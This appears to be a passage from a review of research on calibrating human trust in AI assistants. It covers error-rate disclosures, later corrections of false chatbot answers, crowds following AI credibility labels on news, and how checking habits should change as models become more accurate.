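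Work by Cabrera and colleagues, summarised in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, found that telling people where an AI tended to fail helped them find its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. General warnings helped much less. A standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. No experiment in the review compared how carefully people check AI answers on different subjects, so the work by Cabrera and colleagues is the nearest evidence on that question.

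General warnings probably fail because they apply equally to every answer, so users can't tell which ones to check. A specific error rate, such as "wrong on about one in five dosage questions", helps them decide. The rate should appear beside the answer, since few people would look it up on a separate page.

Companies would have an incentive to publish rates from easy questions. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns that optimistic messages based on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, can lead people to stop checking. An outside body could reduce this risk by testing a random sample of users' real questions, as long as it protected their privacy. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the company changed the model, because the old rates could make the new model seem more or less accurate than it is.

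### Correcting an answer later

When an AI assistant misreports a newspaper's story, the assistant's provider can often find out who received the false answer if it keeps records of conversations, whereas the newspaper can't. The provider could then send all those users a correction, which would give them some of the feedback they otherwise lack.

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared three ways of correcting a chatbot. They had 120 people chat with "Drew", a friendly bot that made small talk and then made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the same session, either Drew itself, a web page or an expert chatbot called "Dr. Kerry" corrected the claim.

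All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally. People rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.76 when the web page corrected it and 4.79 when Dr. Kerry did. Some participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty.

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to the chatbot's credibility. But they didn't measure trust before the error or include a group that received no correction, so the experiment shows only that self-correction did less damage than the alternatives. Less damage may not be desirable, because the chatbot had given false health advice and a user who trusts it as much as before may have learned too little. One participant said the correction had reinforced their trust. To calibrate trust, a correction should change how much people rely on similar answers in future, but the experiment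 didn't test this.

The corrections came within minutes, before anyone had acted on the advice. In real use, a correction might arrive weeks later, when the user has forgotten the question or already acted on the advice. Users might also assume that any answer without a correction was right. If 5 of 100 answers are wrong and the company corrects two of them, about 3% of the uncorrected answers are wrong, so the absence of a correction is only weak evidence of accuracy.

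### When everyone sees the same AI verdict

The users discussed so far decide alone. On social media, people also see what others think, and an AI verdict on a news story can influence them all at once. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when a platform attaches an AI credibility indicator to a story.

In the model, a story is either real or fake, with equal probability, and people judge it one after another. Each person has a private impression of the story and sees the AI's verdict and all earlier judgments, but not the impressions behind those judgments. People weight each piece of evidence by the logarithm of the odds that it is right. An impression that is right 70% of the time has a weight of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, while a verdict that is right 85% of the time has a weight of about 1.73.

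If people believe the AI is at least as accurate as their own impressions, the first person follows it whatever their own impression is. The second person therefore learns nothing new from the first person's judgment and follows the AI too. Everyone ends up agreeing with the AI, so the crowd is right exactly as often as the AI is. An outsider might mistake these identical judgments for independent opinions.

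If people trust the AI less than themselves, early judgments still affect whether others follow it. When the first person agrees with the AI, the combined evidence is strong enough for everyone else to follow it too. When the first two people disagree with it, everyone else follows them instead. If the first disagrees and the second agrees, their judgments cancel out and the process starts again.

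The table shows how often the crowd ends up right when private impressions are 70% accurate. Without an indicator, the crowd is right 70% to 75% of the time, depending on how the model treats ties.

| AI's true accuracy | Crowd trusts the AI less than itself | Crowd trusts the AI at least as much as itself |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 55% |
| 80% | 83% | 80% |
| 95% | 87% | 95% |

The crowd does much worse when it over-trusts the weak indicator than when it has no indicator, while under-trusting the strong one wastes some of its accuracy but still leaves the crowd better off than without it. With these numbers, the crowd does best if it follows the AI only when the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time.

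The asymmetry depends on people being fairly good judges. To compare the model with real behaviour, Lu and colleagues used an earlier experiment with 480 groups of 11 people, whose private impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time. At that level, a crowd without an indicator would do little better than chance, so even a fully trusted indicator with 55% accuracy would do no harm. But under-trusting a good indicator would. The experiment's AI was 75% accurate, and by the model's formula a crowd that under-trusted it would be right only about 60% of the time.

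The model also assumes that people's impressions are independent of each other and of the AI's errors. But a convincing fake may fool both the AI and most people, leaving too few early doubters to correct the error. Nobody in the model can check a story, learn the truth later or leave for a worse source. If people who distrust the AI turn to rumours instead, under-trust could leave them worse off than before. Someone using an assistant alone can also lose a lot by ignoring accurate answers. A person who is right 70% of the time loses 15 percentage points of accuracy by following an assistant that is right 55% of the time, but 25 by ignoring one that is right 95% of the time.

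In the experiment that Lu and colleagues used, people on average gave the AI's verdict about half as much weight as their own impression, but more weight than the judgments of three other people. About a fifth belonged to a group that gave the AI's verdict at least as much weight as their own impression. The AI had more influence relative to other people's judgments when people saw its verdict before forming an impression, so a platform could reduce over-reliance by showing the verdict afterwards. Lu and colleagues prefer giving different users verdicts from independent AI systems. In a simulated crowd with mixed levels of trust, this raised accuracy from 77% to 88% with a weak AI. The gain would be smaller with real systems, which learn from much of the same data and probably share many errors.

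*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) shows how widely people accept AI verdicts on political news. The study's 1,000 participants rated the accuracy of 21 headlines and how likely they were to share each one. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, some saw a political bias label from the news service Ground News, some saw that label reversed, and some saw neither.

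ChatGPT's assessment was directly about accuracy, unlike a label saying that AI wrote an article. People gave the highest ratings to headlines that ChatGPT assessed as accurate and the lowest to those it assessed as inaccurate. Its assessments had a similar influence across political groups, whereas the Ground News labels had less effect on conservatives. The numbers of likes and shares made no clear difference.

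The paper's title overstates the comparison, because the Ground News labels raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT did, although ChatGPT had the larger effect on willingness to share. The two kinds of label also gave different information, since a political bias label doesn't indicate whether a headline is true. More importantly, the reported results don't show whether people became better at telling true headlines from false ones. An AI whose verdicts persuade people across the political spectrum could correct a lot of partisan error, but it could also spread its own errors just as widely.

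### What changes as assistants improve

People can keep distrusting assistants because of errors that newer models no longer make. Suppose a user learned in 2025 that an assistant was wrong 20% of the time, and a newer version is wrong only 2% of the time. If each error wastes 50 minutes and each check takes 2, checking was worthwhile with the older version, whose errors wasted an average of 10 minutes per answer, but isn't with the newer one, whose errors waste an average of 1. A user who keeps checking everything wastes a little effort, but one who stopped using the assistant loses far more, because 98 of every 100 answers would have been right.

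Users can also make the opposite mistake and trust the new version completely. If an error would cost 500, a 2% chance of error means an expected loss of 10, so the answer is still worth checking. A user who assumes an error rate of one in a thousand would expect a loss of 0.5 and skip the check. Skipping a necessary check can cost the full 500, which is more than an unnecessary check would cost. For expensive decisions, too much suspicion is therefore safer than too little, as long as it leads people to check answers and not simply reject them.

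Rarer errors also give users less to learn from. Someone who asks five questions a week of an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time will get two or three wrong answers a year. If they notice one in four, they will catch less than one a year, too few to learn which subjects the assistant is bad at. *When Should Users Check?* suggests that, as assistants improve, occasional checks will matter less for catching errors and more for keeping people from becoming complacent.

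A company can't rely on users to find those errors themselves, so it would have to give them more of the evidence, including up-to-date error rates and later corrections. No one knows whether that would keep people's trust in line with accuracy over several versions of an assistant. Most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour, and none followed the same users from a worse model to a better one.
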